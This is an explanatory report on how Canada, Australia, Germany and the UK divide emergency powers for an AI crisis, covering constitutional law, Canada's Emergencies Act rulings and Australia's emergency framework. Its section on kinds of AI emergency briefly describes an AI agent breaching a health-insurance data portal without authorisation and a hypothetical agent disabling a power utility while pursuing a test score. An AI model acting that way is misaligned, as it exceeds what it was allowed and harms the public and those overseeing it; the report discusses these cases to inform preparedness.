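# Dividing emergency powers in an AI crisis: Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom

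## What would an AI emergency require governments to divide?

An AI emergency is an event in which the misuse, failure or uncontrolled behaviour of an AI system threatens serious harm and requires a government response beyond routine work. In Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, no single government controls everything such a response would need. Ambulances, hospitals, most police forces and the officials who order evacuations usually answer to a regional or local authority. The central government largely handles telecommunications, intelligence, defence and dealings with foreign technology companies. The central governments are Ottawa, the Commonwealth of Australia, the German Federation (Bund) and the UK government. The regional governments are Canada's provinces and territories, Australia's states and territories, Germany's sixteen Länder, and the devolved governments of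 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

### Federation and devolution

In a federation the constitution itself divides power between two levels of government, and neither level can redraw the line alone. Canada's Constitution Act of 1867 has one list of subjects for the federal parliament and another for the provinces. Australia's constitution lists the Commonwealth's powers and leaves the remainder to the states. Under Germany's Basic Law the Länder are responsible unless the text provides otherwise, and not even a constitutional amendment may abolish the division of the country into Länder. When Ottawa and a province disagree about who may act, a court can settle the matter, though usually long after the event. (The Canadian and Australian territories are an exception, since they hold their powers under ordinary federal legislation.)

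Devolution has a weaker legal basis than federalism, though the two can look much the same to a resident. From 1998 the UK Parliament set up legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast by ordinary Acts. It gave them subjects such as health (devolved matters) and kept others such as defence and telecommunications (reserved matters). Parliament can still make law on devolved matters. By convention it does not normally do so without the devolved legislature's consent, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that judges cannot enforce this convention. A Scottish minister in a dispute with London therefore has a political argument where a Canadian premier would have a constitutional one. England has no government of its own, so the same UK minister may speak for England on one subject and for the whole UK on the next.

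Emergency management in all four countries mostly works from the local level up. Fire crews, police officers and the municipality respond first. If they run short, they call on their neighbours, then on the regional government, and finally on the central government. Each higher level steps in when asked or when the level below plainly cannot cope. The reasons are largely practical, since most emergencies are small and local crews are already there and know which road floods and which nursing home has no generator. There is also a constitutional reason, since a province that asks for federal helicopters keeps control of the operation they support.

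The arrangement assumes that the event happens in a particular place, that the people nearest to it see it first, and that some neighbour is unharmed and has crews to lend. These assumptions are so ordinary that planners seldom need to defend them, but all three could be false in an AI emergency.

### What people mean by "emergency powers"

The term "emergency powers" covers three largely unrelated things. In its strict sense, it means legal powers available only after a formal legal declaration of emergency. A premier or minister may then be able to order people out of a town, close roads, requisition equipment or make regulations without the usual parliamentary steps.

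People also use it for coordination without command. A lead agency is the department or body responsible for coordinating the response to a given kind of emergency. Its officials may chair meetings, keep the shared account of what is happening and draft the common message, but have no authority to give orders to a hospital.

A central government can also provide money or personnel, by paying for repairs or lending soldiers to fill sandbags where a regional commander wants them. This work gives the soldiers no police powers.

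Mixing these up leads to mistakes about who is in charge. A central government that sends several thousand soldiers has not taken over the response. A government that has declared an emergency may have gained wide control over roads and property, but that control does not help against a model running in a data centre abroad. The authority to make a telecommunications company block a service may come from ordinary telecommunications or security law, which a minister can use without declaring an emergency. Who can declare an AI emergency and who can act on the AI system are therefore separate questions, and different governments may hold the two powers.

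### Three kinds of AI emergency

The most familiar kind of AI emergency is misuse, in which the system works as built and people use it to do harm. For example, a criminal group might use a model to find a flaw shared by hospital networks in several regions and exploit it in all of them on the same night.

In a loss of control, an AI system acts in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended or authorised. In a small case in June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

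The remaining kind of emergency is the failure of a widely used system, which can happen without an attacker or any strange behaviour. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals across the world. A bad update to an AI model that many hospitals used to sort incoming patients could spread in the same way.

The distinction affects how governments divide the work because each kind of event involves different people. Misuse brings in the police and the intelligence services. In a loss of control, the developer's engineers may be the only people able to reconstruct what the system did. In a failure, the operator and regulator of the affected service respond first. In the first hours, though, all of them may be facing the same computer outage in a hospital emergency department, unable to tell which kind of event it is.

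### The five tasks

Whatever the kind, a response contains five tasks, and they make it possible to compare countries whose laws use very different words.

1. Noticing the event. Somebody has to see that something is wrong, connect it to an AI system and tell a government that can act. For a flood this is trivial. For an AI emergency the developer may know first, from its own logs, or may learn of it from a hospital that has no idea what it is reporting.
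2. Declaring and leading. This covers the decision whether to make an emergency declaration, and the choice of lead agency, which many emergencies need even where nobody declares one.
3. Acting on the AI system. Officials or engineers may close an account, withdraw a model, block access to a service, repair the flaw or preserve the logs.
4. Handling the effects on the ground. Hospitals go back to paper, police direct traffic where the signals have failed, and councils check on people who depend on powered equipment at home.
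5. Informing the public. People need to know what has happened, what to do and whom to believe, possibly while convincing fakes of official messages circulate.

In a flood, a province or a state can do most of this with its own staff. In an AI emergency, the effects on the ground are still regional and local, but action on the system falls to the central government or to a company in another country. The people doing each task need information from the others. A hospital manager deciding whether to cancel operations needs to know if the model will be off for an hour or a week. Whoever is about to switch it off needs to know how many hospitals rely on it, because a shutdown ordered without that information could do more harm than the fault.

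Governments have so far put more work into noticing an AI emergency than into the other four tasks. The Future Society, an organisation that works on preparedness for AI emergencies, counts three jurisdictions that now require AI incident reports: California, New York and the European Union. By that count, Germany is the only one of the four countries covered by such a requirement, because it is an EU member. The organisation adds that "reporting is not response", citing the United States, where it finds no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Similarly, a central government that receives a report has completed only one of the five tasks, and possibly the one that a regional government most needed to share.

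### Why the division is hard

Emergency powers mostly apply within a defined area, such as the province or district for which a premier declares an emergency. An AI model can't usefully be tied to one place, because its developer may be in California, its servers in several countries and its users everywhere. As a result, no regional government has an obvious claim to lead the response or an obvious duty to start it.

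The effects also reach many regions at once. Mutual aid between neighbouring regions works when a flood hits only one of them, but it fails when both need the same few specialists at the same time. An event spread across regions can also be hard to recognise. Ten hospitals in ten regions may each record a minor software fault, and only somebody who sees all ten reports would suspect a common cause. This is a strong argument for a central role in detecting such events, but a much weaker one for central command of the hospitals.

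Distance from the developer adds to the problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest public models, are all American companies. A German Land or an Australian state may have no contact at these companies who can be reached at night, and no legal means of compelling a response. The central government is better placed, but it too may have to request cooperation or rely on whatever information the US government chooses to share.

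Officials may also disagree about what the event is. Suppose an AI model used in hospitals begins to recommend wrong doses. A health ministry would see a danger to patients and want the software off the wards. A cyber agency might suspect an intrusion and want the machines left running so that its analysts can monitor them. Police investigators would see a possible crime and want no data erased.

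A hazard-based plan assigns leadership by the cause of an emergency, so nobody can be sure who leads until someone identifies the cause, which could take days. An all-hazards plan uses the same arrangements whatever the cause and responds to the effects. It can start sooner, but the people it puts in charge may be experts in evacuation who know nothing about AI models. Proposals for a separate AI plan respond to these two problems.

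### A warning that reached national governments first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, medical records and official messages private. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government before going public and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

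This was a warning, not yet an AI emergency. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. The worry is later misuse, because, as the companies pointed out, laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

By then the public had received the news in pieces. On 2 December, three US agencies disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but did not identify the algorithms. According to Caruana (2026), in *Apple backs a fast move to post-quantum encryption*, the agencies jointly wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of US national security systems to speed up their migration immediately,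 and described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat". The two messages are compatible because they were for different audiences, but a reader who saw both could understandably have missed that. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

On 30 November, Anthropic had also published unrelated research into a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told British journalists on 3 December that the two matters were separate. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he confirmed the discovery was new and valid, and said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels.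 When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those were questions for the NSA, so the British public depended on a foreign agency for part of the answer. According to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026), the Prime Minister's office, like Washington, described the risk as possibly serious but neither imminent nor pervasive.

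In the other three countries, public statements also came from central bodies. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Commonwealth's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published posts on 2 and 3 December, which Caruana quotes. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended that companies, public authorities and other organisations switch quickly to quantum-safe cryptography (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) on 5 December. The centre said Canadians could keep trusting the encryption they rely on, and it called on "the Government of Canada and organizations" to move high-priority systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035. That wording doesn't mention provincial governments, so a provincial health ministry,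 which has millions of patient records to protect, would have to count itself among the "organizations".

No published account establishes whether anyone told the regional governments beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI named only the US government among those they had informed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security did not mention the provinces, and Whitehouse's remarks, as Martin reported them, contain nothing about Edinburgh, Cardiff or Belfast. Officials may have briefed their regional counterparts in confidence, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that they did not. It is also unclear when Ottawa, Canberra and Berlin found out. Canada and Australia share intelligence with the United States and Britain through the Five Eyes partnership, to which Germany does not belong.

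In this case, a late briefing would probably have done the regions little harm. There was good reason for secrecy, because each additional person who knew the details made a leak more likely. The useful step was to replace old cryptography, which takes years and requires no secret knowledge. The same route would work much worse during an attack on hospital records. Provincial or Scottish officials would have to decide that night which systems to disconnect. They would need details from a classified channel that ends in the national capital, and someone there would first have to decide how much to tell them.

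## What can Ottawa and the provinces each do in Canada?

Canada's federal government would normally need the Emergencies Act to give orders on provincial subjects, such as hospitals, during an AI emergency. The threshold for using the Act is deliberately high. The federal Cabinet first used it in 2022, and two courts have since ruled that use unlawful. In October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, so the threshold could still change.

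### The constitutional starting point

The Constitution Act, 1867 gives the provinces power over hospitals, municipal institutions, the administration of justice, property and civil rights, and matters of a merely local or private nature. A provincial legislature can therefore regulate a hospital that uses an AI model and the contract under which the hospital bought it. The federal Parliament has power over criminal law, defence and telecommunications networks that cross provincial borders, but emergencies are not on either government's list of powers.

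Parliament's emergency power comes instead from its general constitutional power to make laws for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada. Judges long ago interpreted those words as allowing Parliament to legislate on provincial subjects in a crisis, typically a war. The Supreme Court went further in 1976 in the Anti-Inflation Reference, an advisory opinion on a federal law that controlled prices, profits and wages. The Court upheld the law as a use of emergency power in peacetime, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Inflation Act Reference* explains. The judges split seven to two (Mackenzie, *The Anti-Inflation Act and Peace, Order and Good Government*). According to Lyon's *The Anti-Inflation Act Reference*, the opinion established that the emergency doctrine covers more than "war, famine and pestilence".

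If inflation can be an emergency, a software failure that shuts hospitals presumably can be too. The Court also considered an agreement that Ontario's government had signed with Ottawa to apply the controls to the province's public sector. Lyon concluded from the Court's treatment of this agreement that governments combining federal and provincial powers need the approval of both Parliament and the provincial legislature. Under that rule, a premier could not hand provincial powers to Ottawa during an AI emergency by agreement alone, unless legislation already allowed it.

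### How a province declares an emergency

Each province has its own emergency statute. As it stood in 2022, Ontario's Emergency Management and Civil Protection Act defined an emergency as a danger of major proportions that could cause serious harm to people or substantial damage to property. The cause could be a force of nature, a disease or other health risk, an accident, or an act, intentional or not.

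The provincial cabinet could declare an emergency. The premier could also declare one alone if time was short, but that declaration lapsed after 72 hours unless cabinet confirmed it. A declaration lasted 14 days, and cabinet could extend it by another 14. Any longer extension needed a vote in the legislature. During the emergency, cabinet could order evacuations, close premises, restrict travel, obtain necessary supplies and require people to disclose information needed for the response.

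Ontario used these powers on 11 February 2022, when protesters were blocking downtown Ottawa and several border crossings. The mayor of Ottawa had declared a municipal emergency on 6 February, and the federal declaration followed on 14 February. In just over a week, three levels of government had separately declared emergencies over the same protest.

Ontario's broad definition of an emergency would be useful in an AI crisis. If hospital software began to fail across the province, cabinet could probably act without knowing whether the cause was a bad update or an attack, because the definition covers both. It could then order hospitals to stop using the model, but it would have much more trouble compelling the developer in California or a national telecommunications company that Ottawa regulates.

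### The Emergencies Act, step by step

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) replaced the War Measures Act, under which a Cabinet proclamation was conclusive proof that war or insurrection existed. Cabinet must now have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a national emergency, meaning an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other law of Canada can deal with effectively. The situation must also either seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety and exceed "the capacity or authority of a province", or seriously threaten the federal government's ability to preserve Canada's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

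"Capacity" means people and equipment, and "authority" means legal power. A province may have enough doctors and police officers but no authority over a foreign AI company.

Cabinet must also fit the emergency into one of four types.

| Type of emergency | Required cause | First time limit | Consultation with provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | A natural phenomenon, disease, accident or pollution | 90 days | Every province with direct effects, beforehand |
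| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada | 30 days | Every province with effects, normally beforehand |
| International | Intimidation, coercion or serious force involving Canada and another country | 60 days | Every province, as far as Cabinet finds appropriate and practicable |
| War | Real or imminent armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | 120 days | Every province, as far as Cabinet finds appropriate and practicable |

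Cabinet can renew any of these declarations more than once. It must consult the provinces but does not usually need their consent. In 2020, Ottawa consulted the premiers about a declaration for the pandemic, and they refused to support one.

A province has something close to a veto over the federal declaration of some emergencies within its borders. If the effects of a public order emergency are confined to one province, Cabinet may not declare it until that province has indicated that the situation exceeds its capacity or authority. The same rule applies to a public welfare emergency whose direct effects are confined to one province or occur principally there. If a faulty model harmed hundreds of patients in Quebec and a handful in New Brunswick, Quebec's government could prevent a federal declaration of a public welfare emergency by not indicating this.

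The two types of emergency also differ in when Cabinet must consult the provinces. If a public order emergency affects several provinces, Cabinet may consult one of them after the declaration if waiting would unduly jeopardise the operation. The public welfare provisions contain no such exception, so Cabinet would have to consult every affected provincial government first, even when time is short.

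After declaring a public welfare emergency, Cabinet can order evacuations, restrict travel, requisition property and regulate the distribution of essential goods and services. It can also direct people to provide essential services they are competent to provide, for reasonable compensation. In theory, it could requisition a data centre in Canada or send technicians to hospitals. But Cabinet must not unduly impair a province's own emergency measures, and it gains no control over provincial or municipal police. Breaking its orders carries a fine of up to 5,000 dollars or up to five years in prison. The fine would do little to deter a foreign developer, and the prison term would matter mainly to people within reach of a Canadian court.

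Within seven sitting days of the declaration, ministers must ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm it, giving their reasons and a report on the consultations. If either House votes against confirming it, the declaration ends that day. Ten senators or twenty members of the House of Commons can also force a debate on revoking it. A joint committee reviews how Cabinet uses its powers. Cabinet must order an inquiry within 60 days of the end of the emergency, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days.

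### The 2022 declaration and the courts

In late January 2022 thousands of people drove to Ottawa to protest against COVID-19 rules, and their trucks blocked the streets around Parliament for about three weeks. Others blocked border crossings in several provinces. On 14 February Cabinet declared a public order emergency. The emergency measures included banning some public assemblies and directing banks to freeze protesters' assets (Bronskill 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*).

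The mandatory inquiry, the Public Order Emergency Commission led by the judge Paul Rouleau, concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the legal standard. Richard Mosley, a Federal Court judge, ruled in January 2024 that it had not. In *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), three Federal Court of Appeal judges unanimously upheld Mosley's ruling.

The judges first objected to the evidence of a security threat. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency, had assessed that the protests did not meet the legal definition of such a threat. Cabinet was free to disagree. Officials had requested another assessment, but Cabinet acted before it was complete. Apart from a cache of weapons at Coutts, Alberta, the judges found very little hard evidence of serious violence or threats of it. In their view, harm to trade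 did not qualify.

Cabinet also had not shown that existing law was inadequate. The police in Ottawa needed more officers, and creating new offences would not provide them. On the day of the declaration, the head of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had advised that police had "not yet exhausted all available tools". Ontario could have sent more provincial police, but the federal government did not address that possibility in its written reasons.

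The judgment's findings on provincial capacity matter most for the division of powers. Federal officials consulted the provinces only a few hours before the declaration, and most provinces said it was unnecessary. Only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland appear to have supported it. Government lawyers argued that the emergency crossed provincial borders, so no single province could resolve all of it. The judges replied that provinces can never act outside their own territory, so every cross-border problem would pass the test under this argument. They also held that a province does not lack capacity merely because it chooses not to act or acts in a way Ottawa dislikes.

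Under the judgment, Cabinet does not have to examine every statute before acting or wait indefinitely while provinces decide whether they can cope. If the country's sovereignty or security is at serious risk, Cabinet can rely on the other branch of the definition, which has no test of provincial capacity.

The government's main complaint is that the lower courts were, in its lawyers' words, "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (Bronskill, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). The complaint has some merit, since Cabinet had to decide while blockades were still appearing. But the appeal judges relied heavily on material Cabinet already had, including the CSIS assessment and the provinces' objections. Judges have usually deferred to governments on declarations of emergency (Administrative Law Matters, *Not Such an Emergency*,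 2026), so the ruling was a departure.

The Supreme Court of Canada has not yet set a hearing date for the appeal. Its docket in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists deadlines of 1 February 2027 for the government's written argument and 10 May for arguments from some interveners. In an AI emergency this winter, federal lawyers would have to advise Cabinet on the basis of the Court of Appeal's judgment.

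That would weaken the most obvious argument for federal control, that the crisis affects every province at once. Cabinet would have to explain what the provinces could not do. A shortage of AI specialists might count, but only if Ottawa could not lend them some. The appeal judges cited a 1987 federal working paper that treated ordinary federal assistance as part of a province's available resources.

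Lack of authority over a foreign developer is a better argument, but it must still meet the last-resort condition. If telecommunications law or the federal critical cyber systems legislation already allows a minister to order the necessary step, the situation is not legally a national emergency. A declaration will therefore be harder to justify as Ottawa's everyday powers over AI systems improve.

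Evidence would be another difficulty. The appeal judges required "compelling and credible information", and in an AI emergency much of that might be in a company's logs abroad. Nomi Claire Lazar, a University of Ottawa professor who served on the Rouleau Commission's research council, said in the Canada School of Public Service's *Contemporary Issues in Canadian Federalism Series* (2024) that governments facing a new kind of emergency may have to act before the situation is clear.

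Even after a valid declaration, the Charter of Rights and Freedoms continues to apply. In 2022 Cabinet required financial institutions to disclose, without a warrant, property that they had "reason to believe" belonged to certain people. The Federal Court of Appeal found this an unreasonable search, according to its own summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026). An emergency order that made an AI company hand over its users' conversations on similarly loose terms would be open to the same challenge.

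### Which AI emergencies would qualify?

Each type of national emergency has a required cause, so the difference between failure, loss of control and misuse matters legally.

An AI failure is the easiest kind of crisis to bring under the Emergencies Act, because an "accident" can cause a public welfare emergency. A bad update that makes hospital software recommend wrong doses is an accident in the everyday sense. The Act does not define the word, but a reading that includes software failures seems better, because the list of consequences includes "a breakdown in the flow of essential goods, services or resources", which describes a large software failure fairly well. A lawyer could argue for a narrower meaning, since the neighbouring terms (fire, flood, disease, pollution) are all physical and legislators in 1988 were probably thinking of train crashes and chemical spills. The litigation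 over the Act's use in 2022 did not address the question. The harm would still have to reach the scale of a national emergency, and ten hospitals using paper records for a day would not meet that threshold.

Loss of control is more awkward. A public order emergency may sound right for an AI agent that breaks into computer systems on its own, but the statute borrows its definition of security threats from the CSIS Act. That definition covers four kinds of activity:

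- espionage or sabotage against Canada or its interests;
- foreign-influenced activities that harm Canada's interests and are clandestine, deceptive or threatening;
- serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political, religious or ideological purpose;
- covert unlawful acts, or violence, aimed at undermining or overthrowing the constitutional system of government.

All of these more or less assume that somebody has an aim. But an AI agent might disable a power utility while pursuing a high score on a test. A court would probably not find that the agent had a political purpose, and its developer would not have intended the harm. Government lawyers might still call the result sabotage regardless of motive, but the appeal judges insisted on a strict reading of this definition.

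Cabinet would probably be safer calling the event an accident, since no human intended the harm. Even that is open to argument, because few people would call it an accident if the agent had spent days planning how to get through the utility's defences.

If someone misuses AI, what Ottawa can do depends largely on who the attacker is. A hostile state that used AI to attack the electricity grid could be committing sabotage. If the attack amounted to coercion or serious force, Cabinet could declare an international emergency and take control of a specified industry or service, which is the most useful power here short of war. But Cabinet may not use its international emergency powers to censor, suppress or control the communication of information. An order to block a chatbot might breach that rule, though perhaps not if its purpose was to stop an attack.

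Emergency powers might not cover a criminal gang that wants a ransom. Deliberate extortion is not an accident, and the gang has no political aim. That leaves sabotage, but it is unclear whether a court would apply the term to a crime committed for money.

If the attackers are politically motivated, the meaning of "serious violence" matters. Government lawyers argued that making critical infrastructure unusable is as dangerous as physically damaging it. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this as a reason to treat the blockades as violence, but accepted that destroying or damaging infrastructure that supplies energy for heating homes could qualify. A cyberattack on a hospital falls somewhere between these cases, because it can make every record unreadable without physically damaging any equipment. Proof that patients had suffered bodily harm would make the government's case much stronger.

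In the first hours, the federal Cabinet might not know which of these events it was facing, but it would need reasonable grounds for the type of emergency it declared. Ontario's cabinet could already have declared an emergency by then, because the province's definition is broader.

### Federal help without a declaration

Most federal help does not require an emergency declaration. Under the Emergency Management Act of 2007, federal ministers must plan for the risks in their own fields, and one minister coordinates the work. Federal bodies may respond to an emergency for which a province is responsible only if the province asks for help or has an agreement that provides for it. The province sends its request to Public Safety Canada, the department that handles emergency management. Officials in the department's Government Operations Centre then look for a federal department that can meet the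 request.

On 5 February 2022, Alberta asked Ottawa for equipment and personnel to help move about 70 large vehicles and 75 smaller ones near the border at Coutts. Six days later, Manitoba's premier asked for urgent federal action. The federal government's lawyers later argued that these requests showed the provinces could not cope, but the appeal judges saw them as ordinary cooperation within a federation. A premier can therefore ask for help early without conceding that Ottawa should take over.

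Requests for federal help work well when a province knows what it lacks, such as tow trucks or helicopters. In an AI emergency, a province might most need information it does not know to ask for. It might not know, for example, that three other provinces have reported the same fault, or that the developer has already found the cause. Someone in Ottawa would have to offer that information without being asked.

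Two plans guide the federal government's own response. The Federal Emergency Response Plan covers all hazards. Under it, the department whose normal responsibilities are closest to the emergency leads, and the Government Operations Centre coordinates. The Federal Cyber Incident Response Plan covers serious incidents affecting computer systems outside the federal government. If AI software failed in hospitals across the country, health officials could lead under the first plan and cyber officials under the second.

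The national AI strategy of June 2026, "AI for All", does not appear to put anyone clearly in charge. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, which is broadly favourable to the strategy, describes a mix of targeted legislation, public investment, safety institutions and voluntary codes, but finds no clear oversight authority and no specific means of enforcement against private companies. A Treasury Board directive sets binding rules on automated decisions, but it applies to the federal government's own decisions about individuals. It would not cover a model that a provincial hospital uses to sort patients.

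Ottawa set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024 to research the risks of advanced AI. According to Just Security, the institute "nods toward advanced-AI risk", while the strategy concentrates on public trust and AI adoption. Based on that description, the institute would most likely help other officials understand what a model had done in an emergency. A provincial health minister who wanted the model withdrawn would still have to persuade the company to withdraw it or find a federal minister with the power to order it.

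## How do Australia's states and the Commonwealth share a crisis?

In Australia the states and territories respond to an emergency first and hold most of the legal powers for doing so. The Commonwealth has had a national emergency statute since 2020, but a declaration under it does not put the federal government in charge of state hospitals, police or fire services. Coordination depends mainly on a policy document, the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, which names a leader for each of 14 kinds of hazard, none of which is AI.

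### The states' emergency powers

Section 51 of Australia's constitution lists subjects on which the Commonwealth Parliament can make laws, and emergencies are not among them. The phrase "peace, order, and good government" only introduces the list, so Australian judges, unlike Canadian ones, have not treated it as a separate emergency power. A Commonwealth law for a crisis has to fit a listed subject such as defence, quarantine, telephone and similar services, or foreign corporations.

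In an AI emergency, the last two would provide a fairly secure basis for a law directing an American AI company or requiring an internet provider to block content. A law telling a hospital in Brisbane how to triage patients would need a more inventive legal argument.

State parliaments don't have this difficulty because their lawmaking power is general. Each state has its own emergency statute. Under New South Wales's State Emergency and Rescue Management Act 1989, the premier can declare a state of emergency for up to 30 days. Officials can then direct government agencies, order people out of an area and take control of property. The Act gives fire, flood, accident and epidemic as examples of emergencies, and its definition also covers events that seriously disrupt an essential service. Queensland's Disaster Management Act 2003 also lists the failure of an essential service as a possible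 cause of disaster. If hospitals lost their software, the premier of either state, like Ontario's cabinet, could probably act before anyone knew the cause.

Finding out in time may be harder. New South Wales has its own cyber emergency plan. State agencies must report incidents to its cyber security office within 24 hours of detecting and classifying them, according to iTnews' *NSW to overhaul state cyber emergency plan*. A hospital that mistook an AI fault for an ordinary software problem might never classify it as a cyber incident, and so might not report it.

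### How far the "nationhood" power reaches

The Commonwealth also has a power that is not on the list. In early 2009, during the global financial crisis, Parliament approved one-off payments of up to 900 dollars to millions of taxpayers. Bryan Pape, a law lecturer, argued that the constitution did not authorise the payments. In *Pape v Commissioner of Taxation* (2009), the High Court upheld them by four votes to three.

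The majority relied on section 61 of the constitution, which gives the Commonwealth its executive power. They read it as including a power, which lawyers call the nationhood power, to do things that are peculiarly suited to a national government and that nobody else could do for the nation's benefit. Scale and speed mattered to the result because only the Commonwealth could put that much money into the economy within months. Three of the majority judges compared the government's decision to declaring an emergency after a natural disaster.

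*Pape* does not support a general emergency power, despite that comparison. The case was about giving people money, not ordering them to do anything, and Australian judges have generally been wary of using the nationhood power to justify coercion. Two of the dissenters, Kenneth Hayne and Susan Kiefel, objected that words like "crisis" and "emergency" make a poor constitutional test. In a 2012 case about funding for school chaplains, the High Court also held that the Commonwealth usually needs legislation to spend money outside the ordinary work of government.

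In an AI emergency, the nationhood power might support a rapid national scheme to pay for replacement hospital systems, but it would be a weak basis for ordering a state hospital to install them.

### The National Emergency Declaration Act

During the "Black Summer" bushfires of 2019–20, the Commonwealth had no statute for declaring a national emergency. On 4 January 2020 the Prime Minister, Scott Morrison, announced a compulsory call-out of army reservists. Shane Fitzsimmons, who led the New South Wales Rural Fire Service, said he had learned of it from the media during one of the worst days of the fires.

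A royal commission (a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence) reported that October. It recommended a law that would let the Commonwealth signal how serious an emergency was, mobilise its own agencies quickly and, in limited circumstances, act without a state's request. Parliament passed the National Emergency Declaration Act in December 2020.

The Governor-General, who represents the monarch, makes the declaration, but the Prime Minister must first be satisfied that the legal conditions exist. There must be a recent, current or likely emergency, and it must have caused, or be likely to cause, "nationally significant harm". Such harm can be to people, animals, plants, the environment or property, and it can also be disruption to an essential service. The Prime Minister must see some use for the powers that the declaration unlocks. In addition, at least one of these must apply:

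- every state and territory suffering the harm, or likely to suffer it, has asked for a declaration in writing;
- the emergency makes it impracticable for them to ask;
- the emergency affects Commonwealth interests;
- a declaration is appropriate, given the nature of the emergency and the severity of the harm.

Only one of these conditions has to be met, so an emergency can be declared without a state's request. The last condition is so broad that a Prime Minister could probably rely on it in almost any serious emergency. Without a request, the Prime Minister must consult the affected governments unless that is not practicable. No state has the near-veto that a Canadian province holds over some emergencies within its borders.

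A declaration lasts up to three months. The Governor-General can extend it any number of times, by up to three months each time, and Parliament does not have to vote to confirm it.

A declaration gives the Commonwealth modest powers. Ministers can use powers in other Commonwealth laws, including telecommunications law, that require a declaration or are easier to use under one. They can also suspend or change paperwork requirements in Commonwealth law, so that someone who has lost their documents in a fire can still claim a payment. The Prime Minister can require Commonwealth bodies to report their stockpiles and other available resources. The Act does not let a minister direct a premier or take over a state hospital.

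An AI emergency would fit this Act more easily than Canada's. The Australian statute does not define "emergency" or sort emergencies by cause, so government lawyers would not have to decide whether an AI agent had committed sabotage or had an accident. They would look at the harm, and losing hospital or banking services across several states would make a strong case for a declaration. But the Prime Minister would gain much less by declaring an emergency than a Canadian Cabinet would, and the most useful effect might be to show the public and foreign companies how serious the situation was.

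### The 2022 floods

No Governor-General appears to have made a declaration under the Act. The closest known attempt came in 2022, when floods devastated south-east Queensland and northern New South Wales from late February. The river at Lismore reached its highest recorded level on 28 February. On 9 March, Morrison visited the town and said he intended to recommend a national emergency declaration.

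Queensland's premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, objected that the worst had passed and that the state no longer needed a declaration, and none followed. The Act had probably not required her consent, but a declaration over her public objection would have been politically awkward. It would probably also have added little, because soldiers and disaster payments were already reaching flooded towns under ordinary arrangements.

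For AI, the delay matters more than the disagreement. In the floods, nine days passed between the peak at Lismore and the announcement, although television had clearly shown the damage. In an AI emergency, officials in Canberra might at that point still be establishing that separate faults in Perth and Hobart had the same cause.

### A leader for each hazard

The Act has not been used, so officials have worked with the crisis management framework, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) maintains. Version 4.1, the latest listed in PM&C's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* (2025), made minor administrative changes to a major revision from September 2024.

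The framework is a policy, not a statute, so it organises ministers' existing powers without creating new ones. The Commonwealth supports the states and territories when they ask, or when it judges, after consulting them where practicable, that a crisis exceeds their capacity. If a crisis could affect several jurisdictions, as most AI emergencies could, PM&C expects the Commonwealth to manage it jointly with them.

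PM&C's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) described Commonwealth capabilities that "can ensure decisive action is taken". By November 2026, PM&C had changed the equivalent passage to refer to "critical support to states and territories". The new wording sounds slightly more deferential, but it doesn't change anyone's legal powers.

For each hazard on its list, PM&C designates three leaders at the Commonwealth level:

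- the Lead Minister advises the Prime Minister, works with state counterparts and is usually the main Commonwealth spokesperson;
- the Australian Government Coordinating Agency brings the other Commonwealth bodies together and maintains a national plan for the hazard;
- the Lead Coordinating Senior Official, who works in that agency, runs the coordination from day to day, keeps a shared account of events and decides how much coordination the crisis needs.

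These roles give their holders very little power to issue orders. PM&C specifies that other ministers and officials keep their statutory powers and that agencies still report to their own ministers. If the health department and cyber officials disagree about whether to switch off a hospital's AI model, the lead official can press them to settle it but cannot overrule a minister who has the legal power to decide.

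The arrangements depend on which of four tiers of severity the crisis falls into. In the highest tier, for extreme and catastrophic crises, the Prime Minister becomes Lead Minister unless he or she delegates the role, and the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) coordinates the Commonwealth's response. The Prime Minister can also take the lead in a smaller crisis, or call premiers together in National Cabinet at short notice.

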